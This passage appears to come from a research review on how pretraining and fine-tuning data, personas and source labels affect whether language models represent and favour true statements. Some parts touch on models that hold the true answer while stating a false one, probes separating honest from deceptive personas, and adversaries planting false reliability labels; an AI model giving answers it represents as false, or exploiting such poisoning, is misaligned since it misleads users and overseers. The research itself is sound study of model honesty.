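| True answer | 92.7% | 91.9% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Control for true answer | 47.8% | 45.4% | 45.3% | 46.3% |
| False answer | 96.4% | 94.7% | 90.8% | 79.3% |
| Control for false answer | 24.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 23.9% |

The model seems to compute both answers and then select the one that suits the author. If large models work similarly, training a model to be truthful could be fairly easy, because the training would only need to change which answer the model selects. But the result also means that a model can represent the true answer almost perfectly while giving the false one.

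The corpora differ in how much truth they contain as well as in how it is arranged, which could explain some of the difference in results. When four authors are truthful about non-overlapping sets of operators, at most one author is truthful about any given operator, so only about 30% of the equations can be true, compared with about half in the corpus with a persona. In the transfer experiment, authors A, B and C are truthful in 8 of their 12 author-operator combinations with a persona and in 6 of 12 without one.

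The other reservation, which matters more for corpus design, is that the true definitions are true only because the researchers chose to call them true. In the probing experiment, the true version of an operator adds one random constant to *x* + *y* and the false version adds another. Swapping the words "true" and "false" would leave the same kind of corpus, with two authors in each group. The model has learned that there are two groups, but nothing in the corpus shows which one is right.

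### Personas in larger models

In 2023, Joshi and colleagues also looked for personas in Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions likely to elicit popular misconceptions, such as whether blood type affects personality. Fine-tuning Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions raised its share of truthful answers to the other 164 from 39% to 74% as judged by an automatic grader, and from 32% to 58% as judged by humans. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered the share to 10%, as judged by the automatic grader.

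The training questions contained no facts that would help with the test questions, and fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary trivia produced no improvement. Joshi and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had moved the model towards a truthful persona it had learned in pretraining. They acknowledge a simpler explanation for part of the gain. Many TruthfulQA questions presuppose something false, so a model can improve by learning to say no. On a separate collection of misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

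More recently, in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) found a direction in Llama 3.2-3B's activations that separates honest from deceptive personas. They prompted the model to answer questions as eight deceptive characters, including a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, including a whistleblower, then averaged the activations for each character. The averages varied most along this direction, and the default assistant was close to the honest characters. Probes that used only the three main directions of variation usually transferred better between datasets than probes on the full activations, though some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. These results are useful for monitoring and fit the persona hypothesis. But Mahadik and Skapars did not vary the model's training data, so their results don't show which documents produced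 the direction.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, varied the data at a much larger scale than the arithmetic experiments. They define a persona by what stays constant across one speaker's documents, above all the speaker's values. They created one by adding short first-person reflections by a single imagined speaker to about 10% of the pretraining documents of models with up to 3 billion parameters. After post-training in the same voice, the 3-billion-parameter model gave the highest priority to truthfulness and justice in moral dilemmas, while a model without the reflections favoured learning and creativity. In smaller models, third-person reflections did little to make the model follow the speaker's written principles, so a recurring speaker seems to contribute something that the content alone does not. Minder and colleagues measured values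 and behaviour but did not probe the models for an internal representation of truth.

### Random and coherent errors

The untruthful authors in the arithmetic corpus make coherent errors, meaning errors that follow one consistent rule. Many real errors are also coherent, such as those that follow from a conspiracy theory, while others, such as misremembered dates, have no pattern. Krestnikov tested whether training favours correct answers over both kinds of error.

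The main corpus contains 5,000 mathematical problems. Each appears twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, with no author's name or other label to tell them apart. One problem is to simplify 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x*, which equals 2*x* + 15. In the random version of the corpus, the wrong solution has a plausible miscalculation in place of a correct step, which might give 2*x* + 11. In the coherent version, all wrong solutions to problems of the same type use the same false rule. If the rule is that *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*, the first step gives 6*x* + 5 and the answer is 2*x* + 5.

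Right and wrong solutions are equally common in the corpora, so a model that only reproduces their frequencies should give correct solutions half the probability overall. If it gives them more, something in training favours them. Krestnikov trained transformers with 3.5, 12, 26 and 86 million parameters on these corpora, and larger ones in later experiments.

### Why a single wrong answer is a misleading comparison

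The usual test is pair accuracy, the share of problems for which a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. The measure is misleading when a problem has several wrong solutions.

Suppose half the training solutions to a problem are correct and the other half are spread evenly over ten random errors. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives 50% of its probability to the correct solution and 5% to each wrong one. The correct solution is then ten times as likely as any single wrong one, so if every problem is like this, pair accuracy is 100%, even though the model gives correct solutions no more probability than their share of the training data. If the errors instead follow a coherent rule, each problem has only one wrong solution, which also gets 50%, so the comparison is a tie. Pair accuracy would therefore be much higher for random errors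 than for coherent ones even if training favoured the truth in neither case.

In the revised version of the paper, from November 2026, Krestnikov compares the correct solution with all the wrong ones together:

share = p(correct) / (p(correct) + Σᵢ p(wrongᵢ))

The sum covers every wrong solution the program could have written for the problem. In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.5, as it should be for a model with no preference.

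The correction greatly reduces the measured preference for correct solutions. For the 86-million-parameter model trained on random errors, pair accuracy is 87.4%. The correct solution has 77.6% of the probability when compared with only the wrong solution used in the corpus, and 59.0% when compared with all possible wrong solutions. The preference is therefore 9 percentage points above chance, rather than 28 or 37 by the older measures. A second corpus, in which each problem appears only once, with either a right or a wrong solution, gave almost the same share, 59.4%.

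Results for smaller models are mixed. On the main corpus, the share was only 19% for the smallest model and 44% for the one with 26 million parameters. These low shares don't mean the models preferred errors, because a model that hasn't learned the mathematics also spreads probability over wrong answers. In a related test, the smallest models scored only 64% even after training on correct solutions alone. On the second corpus, the preference for correct answers appeared in models with 12 million or more parameters.

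When the errors were coherent, models of every size trained on the main corpora showed no preference for correct solutions. On the corpus that pairs right and wrong solutions, they ranked the correct one higher in 43.5% to 48.8% of pairs, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. The models' preferences followed the frequency of each system in the training data. When the false system supplied 60% of the solutions, the smallest model ranked the false solution higher in 72% of pairs, and when it supplied 80%, in 90%. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one false solution.

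When errors are random, a model can give the correct solution more weight than its share of the training data, even if errors are the majority. With four random errors for every correct solution, matching frequencies would give the correct one 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%.

The kind of error also affected the solutions that models generated, with the largest of the original models solving 52.8% of problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with coherent ones. Some of this gap may arise because random errors spread probability across many wrong answers, which makes the correct one more likely to rank first. This effect makes accuracy a flawed measure of a model's preference for correct answers, but users still benefit from it because they see the model's top answer.

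### Predictable errors

Unlike random errors, coherent errors follow a rule, take only one form for each problem, and can be predicted by a model that has learned the rule. To isolate predictability, Krestnikov built corpora in which the false answers come from a table of ten offsets, and a digit in the problem determines which offset applies. For example, if the table pairs 7 with an offset of 3, then 17 × 4 comes out as 71 instead of 68. A model can learn to predict these errors from the digit. Krestnikov scored the correct answer against the same set of about 17 possible false answers per problem as in the random condition, so the number of alternatives could not explain a difference between the two conditions.

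The table shows the correct answer's share in larger models. A model that only matches frequencies would score 50%. The coherent condition has a single false rule, so the correct answer is compared with that rule's answer.

| How the corpus chooses the false answer | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| By one false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
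| By an offset that depends on one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

When the offset depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was between 47.6% and 49.2%. When the choice followed a formula that the models never learned, the share was between 53% and 56%, much like in the random condition. So a rule behind the errors lowers the share only if the model can learn it and thus predict which error will come next.

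A share below 50% is not evidence that the models came to prefer falsehood. The correct answer still had 65% of the probability at 474 million parameters when compared with the specific false answer the corpus would have used. The models may only have been less confident in the correct answer. The random and predictable corpora also did not contain the same problems.

The finding that training does not favour truth over a coherent rule has one exception. In another series of corpora, Krestnikov varied how many constants a false rule stored. With a single constant, the rule was as consistent as the others, yet the correct answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and between 57% and 63% in smaller models. This kind of error leaves the rest of the worked solution correct, but Krestnikov has no measured explanation for the difference. It is unclear which coherent falsehoods a model will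 learn as readily as the truth.

The corrected measure also led Krestnikov to withdraw three claims from the first version of the paper, published in March 2026. The most important was that models favour truth more strongly as the false system becomes more complicated to describe, which was the basis for calling truth a "compression artifact". Some of the evidence came from corpora that mixed several false rules. As the number of rules rose from two to ten, pair accuracy rose from 79% to 90%, but the corrected share fell from 48% to 39%. The second claim was that coherent errors make models favour falsehood, a result that was due to solution length. The third was that the preference against random errors exists at every model size. Krestnikov still offers compression as a possible interpretation, but no longer claims that the experiments measured it.

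### Consistency grouping

Consistency grouping means arranging text so that statements of similar reliability appear together, in one document or under one author. A developer could join articles from the same website into one training text, or combine articles from websites with similar records of accuracy. The arithmetic experiment supports grouping across subjects in particular. If an author's reliability on one subject doesn't predict their reliability on another, a general representation of reliability won't help a model predict the text.

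Grouping true and false statements separately does not teach a model which group is true. In the arithmetic corpus, probes could recover the false answer from the activations about as well as the true one. In Krestnikov's main corpora, a model learned a coherent false rule as readily as the correct one. A developer who neatly separates accurate medical text from text that promotes one consistent false theory may therefore produce a model that represents the two as distinct groups, with a clean direction between them. A probe would score well on that direction, but the model would not necessarily favor the accurate group when the context doesn't indicate which group the text belongs to.

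When sources conflicted, agreement with other sources could lead a model to favor one side. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on invented biographies in which two groups of newspapers gave conflicting facts about the same people. For some of these people, additional biographies without a named source supported one group more often than the other. The model then assigned higher probability to that group's facts even about people for whom there was no additional support. When support was equal, it favored neither group.

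The same process could overturn a preference from pretraining. Before it was given any such evidence, the model favoured facts in newspaper style over conflicting facts in the style of a novel 64% of the time. When the supporting biographies agreed with the novel-style text nine times out of ten, the preference reversed. Li and colleagues invented the people, so the model had no way to tell which facts were true. The experiment shows that a model can learn to rely on sources that others corroborate, but this favours true claims only when they are better corroborated than false ones.

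Grouping all the documents that promote one false theory may also help a model learn the theory better, because each document becomes easier to predict from the others. Random errors lose probability in Krestnikov's experiments because the model cannot predict which one will appear. A model that learns the theory better could still confine it to texts by that kind of author, as the arithmetic model did. Neither study tested whether coherent falsehoods influence a model's ordinary answers less when they are grouped than when they are scattered, which is the comparison most useful to a developer.

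### The limits of toy corpora

The arithmetic corpus makes the model's task easier than it would be on web text. Each equation begins with its author's name, which works as a perfect source label, while with most web text a model must infer the author from style and content. Joshi and colleagues also made the true and false definitions about equally hard to compute, whereas real truths may be easier or harder to learn than competing falsehoods. Finally, they assumed that truthful authors agree on nearly everything, but reliable authors often disagree.

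Real falsehoods also conflict with other facts. A false theory about vaccines implies things about hospital admissions that other documents may contradict. Krestnikov tried a version of this by adding checks that connected coherent errors to other problems. In the smallest model, pair accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, but Krestnikov did not calculate the corrected share for this condition, so it is uncertain how much the checks helped. If they do help, coherent falsehood may be less stable in real text than in the main experiments.

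Small experiments may also miss effects that appear at larger scale. Minder and colleagues compared models given the persona from the start of pretraining with models given it only at the end. In unfamiliar dilemmas, the early start reduced risky choices by about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and by about 19 points in one with 3 billion parameters and five times as much training text. Krestnikov's results for predictable errors, however, hardly changed between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, though these models trained on much less text than is usual for their size.

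The largest gap is that Krestnikov measured the models' outputs but did not probe their activations. When a model gives a correct solution and a coherent false one equal probability, its activations might still separate the two systems clearly, or they might not distinguish them at all. Other researchers could look for a truth direction in many of the small models, whose weights still exist, but Krestnikov deleted the weights of the billion-parameter models after scoring their answers.

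## Pretraining runs with source labels on documents

Joshi and colleagues put the author's name before each equation in their arithmetic corpus. Developers can label web text in a similar way with little extra work, because most web corpora record the address of every page. Conditional pretraining gives the model such a label with each document it learns to predict. Several groups have tried this on real text, mostly to make training more efficient. Labels could strengthen representations of truth by showing which documents share a source or, as the theory suggests, weaken them by making it unnecessary for the model to infer reliability from the text.

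### The procedure

Without a label, a model has to infer what kind of text it is reading. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, illustrate this with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. If *f* is the source, the model's prediction is

p(next token | text) = Σ_f p(next token | text, *f*) × p(*f* | text)

Suppose a word has a probability of 0.6 if the source is Wikipedia and 0.1 if it is Reddit, and the text so far makes Wikipedia 70% likely and Reddit 30%. The model should then give the word a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. If a label identifies the source as Wikipedia, the model can predict 0.6 without the factor p(*f* | text).

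The best-known recipe is MeCo ("Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown"), introduced in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025). For the first 90% of training, each document begins with a line giving its web domain, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model reads this line but isn't trained to predict it, because including its tokens in the loss slightly hurt performance in the paper's preliminary experiments.

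For the last 10% of training, the documents have no labels. The model needs this "cooldown" because users rarely supply a label. A model with 1.6 billion parameters that was trained with labels throughout averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests when used without labels. An ordinary model averaged 55.7, and one trained with the cooldown averaged 56.7.

Some developers instead mix labelled and unlabelled documents throughout training, so that the model works without labels at every stage. In *Step 3.5 Flash*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 196-billion-parameter production model with labels giving each document's type, language, domain and source. They included the label tokens in the loss for about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, then excluded them because they hypothesized that the model had by then learned to use the labels.

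### Earlier uses of labels

The idea is older than MeCo. In 2019, the language model CTRL was trained on documents preceded by codes, such as the source domain, so that users could choose what kind of text to generate. Korbak and colleagues (2023) applied the method to behaviour by marking segments of pretraining text as good or bad according to a model of human preferences. According to Castillo and colleagues, this reduced undesirable output, even under adversarial prompts, while the model kept its other abilities. The undesirable text stays in the corpus, so the model can still learn from it.

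According to Gao and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies mixed with unrelated text, and found that the models memorised more when a special token preceded the biographies. They argued that the token helped a model recognise a high-quality source, and that domain names could do the same on the web, so that junk text would take less of the model's capacity away from useful knowledge. However, their corpus had only two sources, and the token separated them perfectly.

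In source-aware training, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) added identifiers to documents in a short stage after pretraining, so that a model could cite the documents its knowledge came from. The model had to predict each identifier from the text before it, unlike in MeCo, where the label comes first and the model does not have to predict it.

### What MeCo achieved

Gao and colleagues trained models of four sizes on DCLM, a filtered web corpus, and tested them without labels. The table gives the average score over ten tests and the score on one of them, TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions.

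| Parameters | Training tokens | Average, ordinary | Average, MeCo | TruthfulQA, ordinary | TruthfulQA, MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 160B | 51.5 | 51.7 | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6B | 160B | 55.7 | 56.7 | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 3B | 160B | 59.2 | 59.8 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8B | 80B | 57.8 | 58.4 | 35.2 | 35.0 |

An ordinary model with 1.6 billion parameters needed 240 billion tokens to reach the average score that MeCo reached with 160 billion, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. The gains at other sizes were smaller, and each figure comes from a single training run. Three ordinary runs that differed only in the last tenth of their data had average scores within 0.2 points of each other, but runs that differed from the start would probably vary more.

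At 1.6 billion parameters, MeCo raised TruthfulQA scores by 2.2 to 7.5 points when models were trained on DCLM or either of two other corpora, but scores fell at the other three model sizes. Labelling documents by website therefore doesn't reliably make a model more truthful.

A user can still influence a MeCo model after the cooldown by putting a web address, real or invented, before the prompt. Gao and colleagues invented an address to suit each test, such as www.factquizmaster.com for a science quiz. These addresses raised MeCo's average score by 0.5 points and the ordinary model's by 0.1. On a common-sense test with no worked examples in the prompt, MeCo scored 60.9 with the address of a trivia site, 54.7 with no address and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The Wikipedia address also made MeCo's output much less toxic. However, training with labels did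 not make the model more sensitive to a label that suggests fact-checking. On TruthfulQA, the invented address www.factcheckfun.com raised MeCo's score by 1.6 points and the ordinary model's by 1.9.

Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string to test how the labels help, and the average was still 56.7. The labels evidently don't need to be meaningful, as long as they mark which documents belong together. Labelling is therefore consistency grouping without moving documents within the corpus. It has the same limitation as the groups in the arithmetic corpus, because a random string doesn't show which group is accurate.

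### Which labels help, and what that means for "reliable"

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared several kinds of label on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained the models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and left one document in ten unlabelled. They labelled documents with the page's full URL for one model, a score for educational quality for another, and one of 576 combinations of topic and format for a third.

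Only the addresses sped up training. After 60 billion tokens, the model trained with them matched an ordinary model trained on all 100 billion. By the end, it averaged 47.8 on nine tests with five worked examples in the prompt, compared with 46.7 for the ordinary model, 46.6 with quality scores and 46.7 with topics. Without the examples, the advantage of addresses shrank from 1.1 points to 0.2. Adding the quality score to the address removed the benefit. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce MeCo's gains, and suggest that differences in data, models and tests may explain why.

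A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), revised the finding about quality scores. The earlier rounded score had only three values, because FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that score at least 3 out of 5. A two-digit score sped up training about as much as URLs did, and more detailed topic labels also helped. The earlier labels were useless more because they were coarse than because of what they described.

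The simplest reliability label, "reliable" or "unreliable", is coarser than any of these and carries at most one bit of information. The ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model in the MeCo experiments has a loss of about 3.7 bits per token, or 3,700 bits on a thousand-token document, and for an ideal predictor the label could remove at most one of those bits. It would probably do little for efficiency, and a graded score might do better. But information can't be the whole explanation for why labels help, because a two-digit score carries only a few bits more. *Beyond URLs* found that even putting the same five meaningless tokens before every document raised the average from 46.7 to 47.1, and it says the reason labels work is still not clearly understood.

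A label can also be useful without speeding up training. In the earlier comparison, topic labels were good for steering. Fan and colleagues generated text from

score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

where the scores are those the model gives each possible next token, and a γ above 1 exaggerates the label's effect. With γ = 1.5 and a health label, GPT-4o's average rating of 50 medical passages rose from 8.0 to 9.1 out of 10. The quality score is the closest of these labels to reliability, and its results were mixed. Exaggerating a top score improved medical text only for the model trained with scores, but it improved history text more for the ordinary model.

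### Labels that decide between competing answers

A reliability label would be most useful if it changed which of two conflicting claims a model states. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested a similar ability using geography. They pretrained models on 41.9 billion tokens of news, with or without each article's web address, country and continent included. They then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency releases census numbers, and checked whether changing the country in the prompt correctly changed the model's preferred answer.

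Models trained with and without labels were both told the country when tested, so the comparison isolates the effect of labels in training. With 1 billion parameters, the preference switched correctly in 7.8% of pairs after labelled training and 6.0% after ordinary training. With 3 billion, the figures were 24.1% and 21.4%. Increasing the model's size raised the percentage by far more than adding labels did at either size.

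A reliability label might have a weaker or stronger effect than this. Each answer to the census question is correct somewhere, so the model needs to keep both. But at most one of two conflicting claims about a vaccine is true, and a developer would want the model to favour that claim even without a label. Fine-tuning experiments test more directly whether training with reliability labels achieves this.

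### The grammar study

Benchmarks and switching rates measure a model's output, but labels could also change its internal representations. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using an artificial language in which they knew every hidden property of every sentence.

Each sentence starts as a single symbol. At each of five levels, a coin toss picks one of two rule sets, which replaces every symbol with two or three new ones. The symbols at the last level form the sentence. With two choices at each level, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The five tosses are hidden properties of the sentence, much like the truth bit in the toy world of Ravfogel and colleagues. A model can infer them from the symbols, but a short extract may fit several grammars.

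Higuchi and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers with labels that revealed none, one, three or all five of the tosses. Half of the training sentences carried the label, and the rest had blank tokens in its place. As in MeCo, label tokens didn't count toward the loss. When tested without labels, all the models predicted the next token equally well on average.

Higuchi and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the coin tosses from the models' activations at different points in a sentence. After five tokens, the probes did little better than chance on models trained with labels for three or five tosses, and notably better on the model trained without labels. Most of this gap had closed after 50 to 100 tokens, but the probes don't show that labels improved the models' representation of the tosses at any length.

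The advantage of labels on long prompts appeared in the text the models wrote. The table shows how often each model completed the beginning of a sentence grammatically.

| Tosses revealed by the label | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
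| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Labels for one or three tosses improved completions of the longer prompts by 2 to 7 percentage points. Complete labels made no clear difference on those prompts, and the model trained with them never produced a grammatical sentence from a five-token prompt.

### Why a label can weaken inference

Higuchi and colleagues explain the results with the same decomposition that describes conditional pretraining. To predict text without a label, a model must infer which label would apply, p(*f* | text), and predict what follows given that label, p(next token | text, *f*). A labelled document supplies the label, so it trains only the prediction, and the model learns to infer labels only from unlabelled documents. A long prompt makes the label easy to infer, so the model can benefit from its better-trained predictions. When the prompt is short, the label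 is harder to infer, and the model does worse because it has had less training at inferring labels.

One measurement fits this account poorly. At the fifth position in a sentence, the four models' losses differed by no more than 0.0001, although their success rates at completing five-token prompts ranged from 81% to zero. A model that could no longer infer the grammar should also have predicted the next token worse, unless knowing the grammar hardly matters for that token. Small errors may build up as a model writes a whole sentence, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

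The argument carries over to truth. In the toy world of Ravfogel and colleagues, inferring whether a text is true reduces the loss by H₂(ρ) bits, where ρ is the share of true texts. If a fraction *q* of texts have a label that reveals this, inferring it saves nothing on those texts, and the average saving falls to

(1 − *q*) × H₂(ρ)

When half the texts are true and 90% are labelled, the saving is 0.1 bits instead of 1. That is still slightly more than the 0.08 bits available when 99% of texts are true and none are labelled, conditions under which the toy models learned to track truth. Partial labelling might therefore delay the truth signal without preventing it, whereas labelling every text would reduce the saving to zero.

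A real source label identifies a website, which is only a rough guide to whether a page is accurate. If accuracy varies among a site's pages, tracking truth within each page can still improve a model's predictions when the site is labeled. The label removes this benefit entirely if falsehoods cluster only because some sites are less accurate than others.

A developer can restore the incentive by putting the label after the document and including it in the loss, so that the model must infer the label from the text. *Beyond URLs* (Fan et al.) found that a rounded quality score or a detailed topic label in this position let a model match ordinary training with 20% fewer tokens. A two-digit quality score did not produce this saving. The model learned to predict the score accurately, but its activations contained less information about the document's topic, which suggests that it had specialised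 too much in the extra task.

Castillo and colleagues put labels before each passage and also train the model to predict the next passage's labels. The labels describe the passage's content using 844 features extracted from another model's activations. The researchers want the labels to override misleading context, so they also splice the training text to make earlier passages less predictive of later ones. The splicing makes the model easier to steer, but a developer who wants a model to judge reliability from the text would want the context to be informative.

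### Has anyone probed for truth?

In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues used probes to predict a document's educational quality, topic and author from a model's activations, and the probes did worst on the ordinary model for all three. Two differences in method may explain why this result seems to contradict the grammar study. Fan and colleagues read the activations up to a hundred tokens into each document, by which point the labelled models in the grammar study had largely caught up with the ordinary one. They also used probes with several layers, which can find information that a linear probe would miss.

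None of these probes tests for truth, so the experiments on web text described here do not measure whether source labels strengthen or weaken a truth direction. A page that clearly explains a false theory can still score highly for educational quality, and the coin tosses in the grammar study are unrelated to accuracy. Joshi and colleagues did probe for truth in models trained with author labels, but had no unlabelled version of their corpus for comparison.

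### Full labelling, partial labelling or none

Labelling every document is the hardest option to justify. A model trained this way is not rewarded for judging reliability from the text itself, and MeCo's results without a cooldown show that it also performs badly when no label is available. This option would suit only a developer who could supply an accurate label every time the model is used.

Training without labels preserves the model's full incentive to infer reliability, but developers give up the efficiency gains and a convenient way to steer the model. If the main aim is a probe that works on single sentences, omitting labels is probably the safest choice on present evidence, because labelled training did the most damage on short texts.

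The effect of partial labelling depends on how much each label reveals as well as on how many documents have one. In the grammar study, labelling only half the sentences did not prevent the damage when labels were detailed, but a label for one toss barely hurt performance on prompts of five tokens or more and improved it on long ones. In the web experiments, however, detailed labels were the ones that sped up training, so a developer may have to choose between labels that make training most efficient and labels that leave the model something to infer. The timing of the unlabelled documents could matter as well. MeCo's final unlabelled stage restores the incentive to infer reliability only at the end of training, while mixing in unlabelled documents keeps it there throughout. Gao and colleagues found little difference between the two in average test scores (56.7 and 56.4), but did not compare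 how well the models inferred a document's source.

Putting a reliability label at the end of the document looks more promising for truth than any of these, because the model is then trained to predict the label from the text. Predicting the label is not quite the same as judging truth, though. If the labels mostly follow a site's reputation, a model could predict them from a professional style without checking any claim against what it knows. If an adversary planted false labels, the model would learn to predict those too.

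## Fine-tuning tests of whether models learn which sources to believe

The pretraining runs with source labels measured how fast models learned and how well a label steered their output. They did not test whether a model learns more from a source that has proved reliable than from one that has often been wrong. Fine-tuning makes this easier to test, because researchers can invent the sources and decide which one is right. Most of the fine-tuning experiments test how the data affects a model's answers, and only a few also examine its activations.

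### Aliases and tags

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each person's name with an alias, a random string such as "xyz", so the model had to learn from the fine-tuning data who each alias was. Some documents were questions with answers, such as what xyz did for a living. Others were definitions, which linked an alias to a name and began with one of two tags that served as source labels. Each tag was six random characters, so any difference in how the model treated the two had to come from fine-tuning.

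Fine-tuning had two stages. In the first, definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers about their alias, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did. In the second, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases for new people. The table shows how the experiment used four aliases, with "hqzvfm" as the reliable tag and "tkwpjd" as the unreliable one.

| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
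|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 definition | hqzvfm xyz Cleopatra | tkwpjd abc Socrates |
| Stage 1 question and answer | What did xyz do? Queen | What was the nationality of abc? United Kingdom |
| Stage 2 definition | hqzvfm bgn Darwin | tkwpjd qwe Curie |
| Test question after stage 2 | What did bgn do? | What did qwe do? |
| Answer that fits the definition | Scientist | Scientist |

Each definition was in a separate document from the questions about its alias, so the model could not copy the answer from its context. In the second stage, only the tag indicated whether a definition was right. The test measures whether the model answers as if bgn were Darwin more often than as if qwe were Curie.

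Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this effect implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning, or learning how to learn, usually requires an algorithm designed for it. Here, ordinary next-token prediction in the first stage would have to change how much the model learns from documents in the second.

### What the models learned

The model used new definitions more when they had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant across 20 repetitions, each with new aliases, new tags and a new division of the people into groups. It was larger when the model was asked directly for the name behind an alias, although the model got fewer of these questions right. Training loss was practically the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict both equally well but relied more on those with the reliable tag when it answered questions.

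The gap grew as the tags became more reliable. When each tag was right about half the time, it had no effect, and the model used a definition only to the extent that it agreed with the answers in training. When the tags were 95% reliable, they outweighed this agreement, and the model used false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one. So a model that has learned to trust a source may also accept its occasional errors, even when other training documents contradict them.

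In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Two invented news sources gave conflicting descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions without a source, each agreeing with one of the two sources. When asked about the other 20, the model gave the more reliable source's description 98% of the time if that source had always been right, and 92% of the time if it had been right in three cases out of four. This task was easier than the alias test because the model only had to recall a description, not draw conclusions from it.

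In the alias experiment, the effect first became noticeable in the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, because a model must have learned that Socrates was not British to detect that a definition is wrong. They also found a weak effect in a very small model trained from scratch on a task about lists of numbers, so pretraining on ordinary text isn't essential. When they gave that model more questions about each alias, its accuracy rose to about 99% and the definitions stopped making a difference. A source label can probably affect what a model learns only where the labelled text adds information that the model can't learn from the rest of the corpus.

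The model partly absorbed the unreliable definitions, which complicates the idea that it learns whom to trust. After the first stage, it did slightly worse on questions about aliases that had a false definition than on questions about aliases that had none, probably because it had learned to associate the alias with the wrong name just from seeing them together.

As a baseline, the second stage included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no explanation for this, though the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one when they combined the data from both stages in a single round of training. The two-stage experiment therefore shows that the model learned less from definitions with the unreliable tag than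 from those with the reliable tag, but it doesn't show that the reliable tag's good record made the model learn more from its definitions.

### Why the label has to come first

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried all six orders of tag, alias and name. On questions that asked for the name, the effect appeared only when the name came last. This is partly due to the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. A definition that puts Cleopatra before xyz therefore does little to help the model answer questions about xyz.

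When the order was alias, name, tag, the effect disappeared on questions about the name and was weaker on the others. The reversal curse doesn't explain this. A likely reason is that a language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so a tag at the end can't influence how the model learns the name. Li and colleagues saw something similar in their experiments with invented newspapers. The model's internal representations grouped newspapers with similar records together when the newspaper's name opened each biography, but not when it came at the end.

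Putting a reliability label at the end of a document rewards a model for judging reliability from the text, but is probably a poor way to make it learn more from reliable documents than from unreliable ones. A developer who wanted both effects might have to put labels at the start of some documents and at the end of others, which none of these studies tried.

### Two possible mechanisms

The first proposed explanation is gradient alignment. The gradient of a document's loss shows how to change every weight in the model to predict that document better. Suppose the model takes a small training step of size η on a definition, and **g** stands for a gradient. The loss on a related question then changes by about

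change in question loss ≈ −η (**g**_definition · **g**_question)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are perpendicular, the model learns the definition but its answer stays the same. According to this hypothesis, the first stage moves the model to a point where the gradients are better aligned for definitions with the reliable tag.

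Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the alignment after the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions. The cosine similarity between the gradients of definitions and their questions was indeed higher for the reliable tag. The reason training would produce this alignment is less clear. Training on small random batches tends to favour weights at which the gradients of different batches agree, and this tendency weakens as batches grow. The effect also weakened with larger batches and nearly vanished when each batch contained the whole dataset, but the model's general accuracy fell too, so the test is inconclusive.

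The second explanation is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions with different tags in slightly different ways, and learn to look up only the reliable ones when it answers a question. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained linear probes to predict which tag had introduced an alias in training, using the model's activations as it read a question about that alias. When definitions followed the usual order of tag, alias and name, the probes couldn't predict the tag or even detect whether the alias had a definition.

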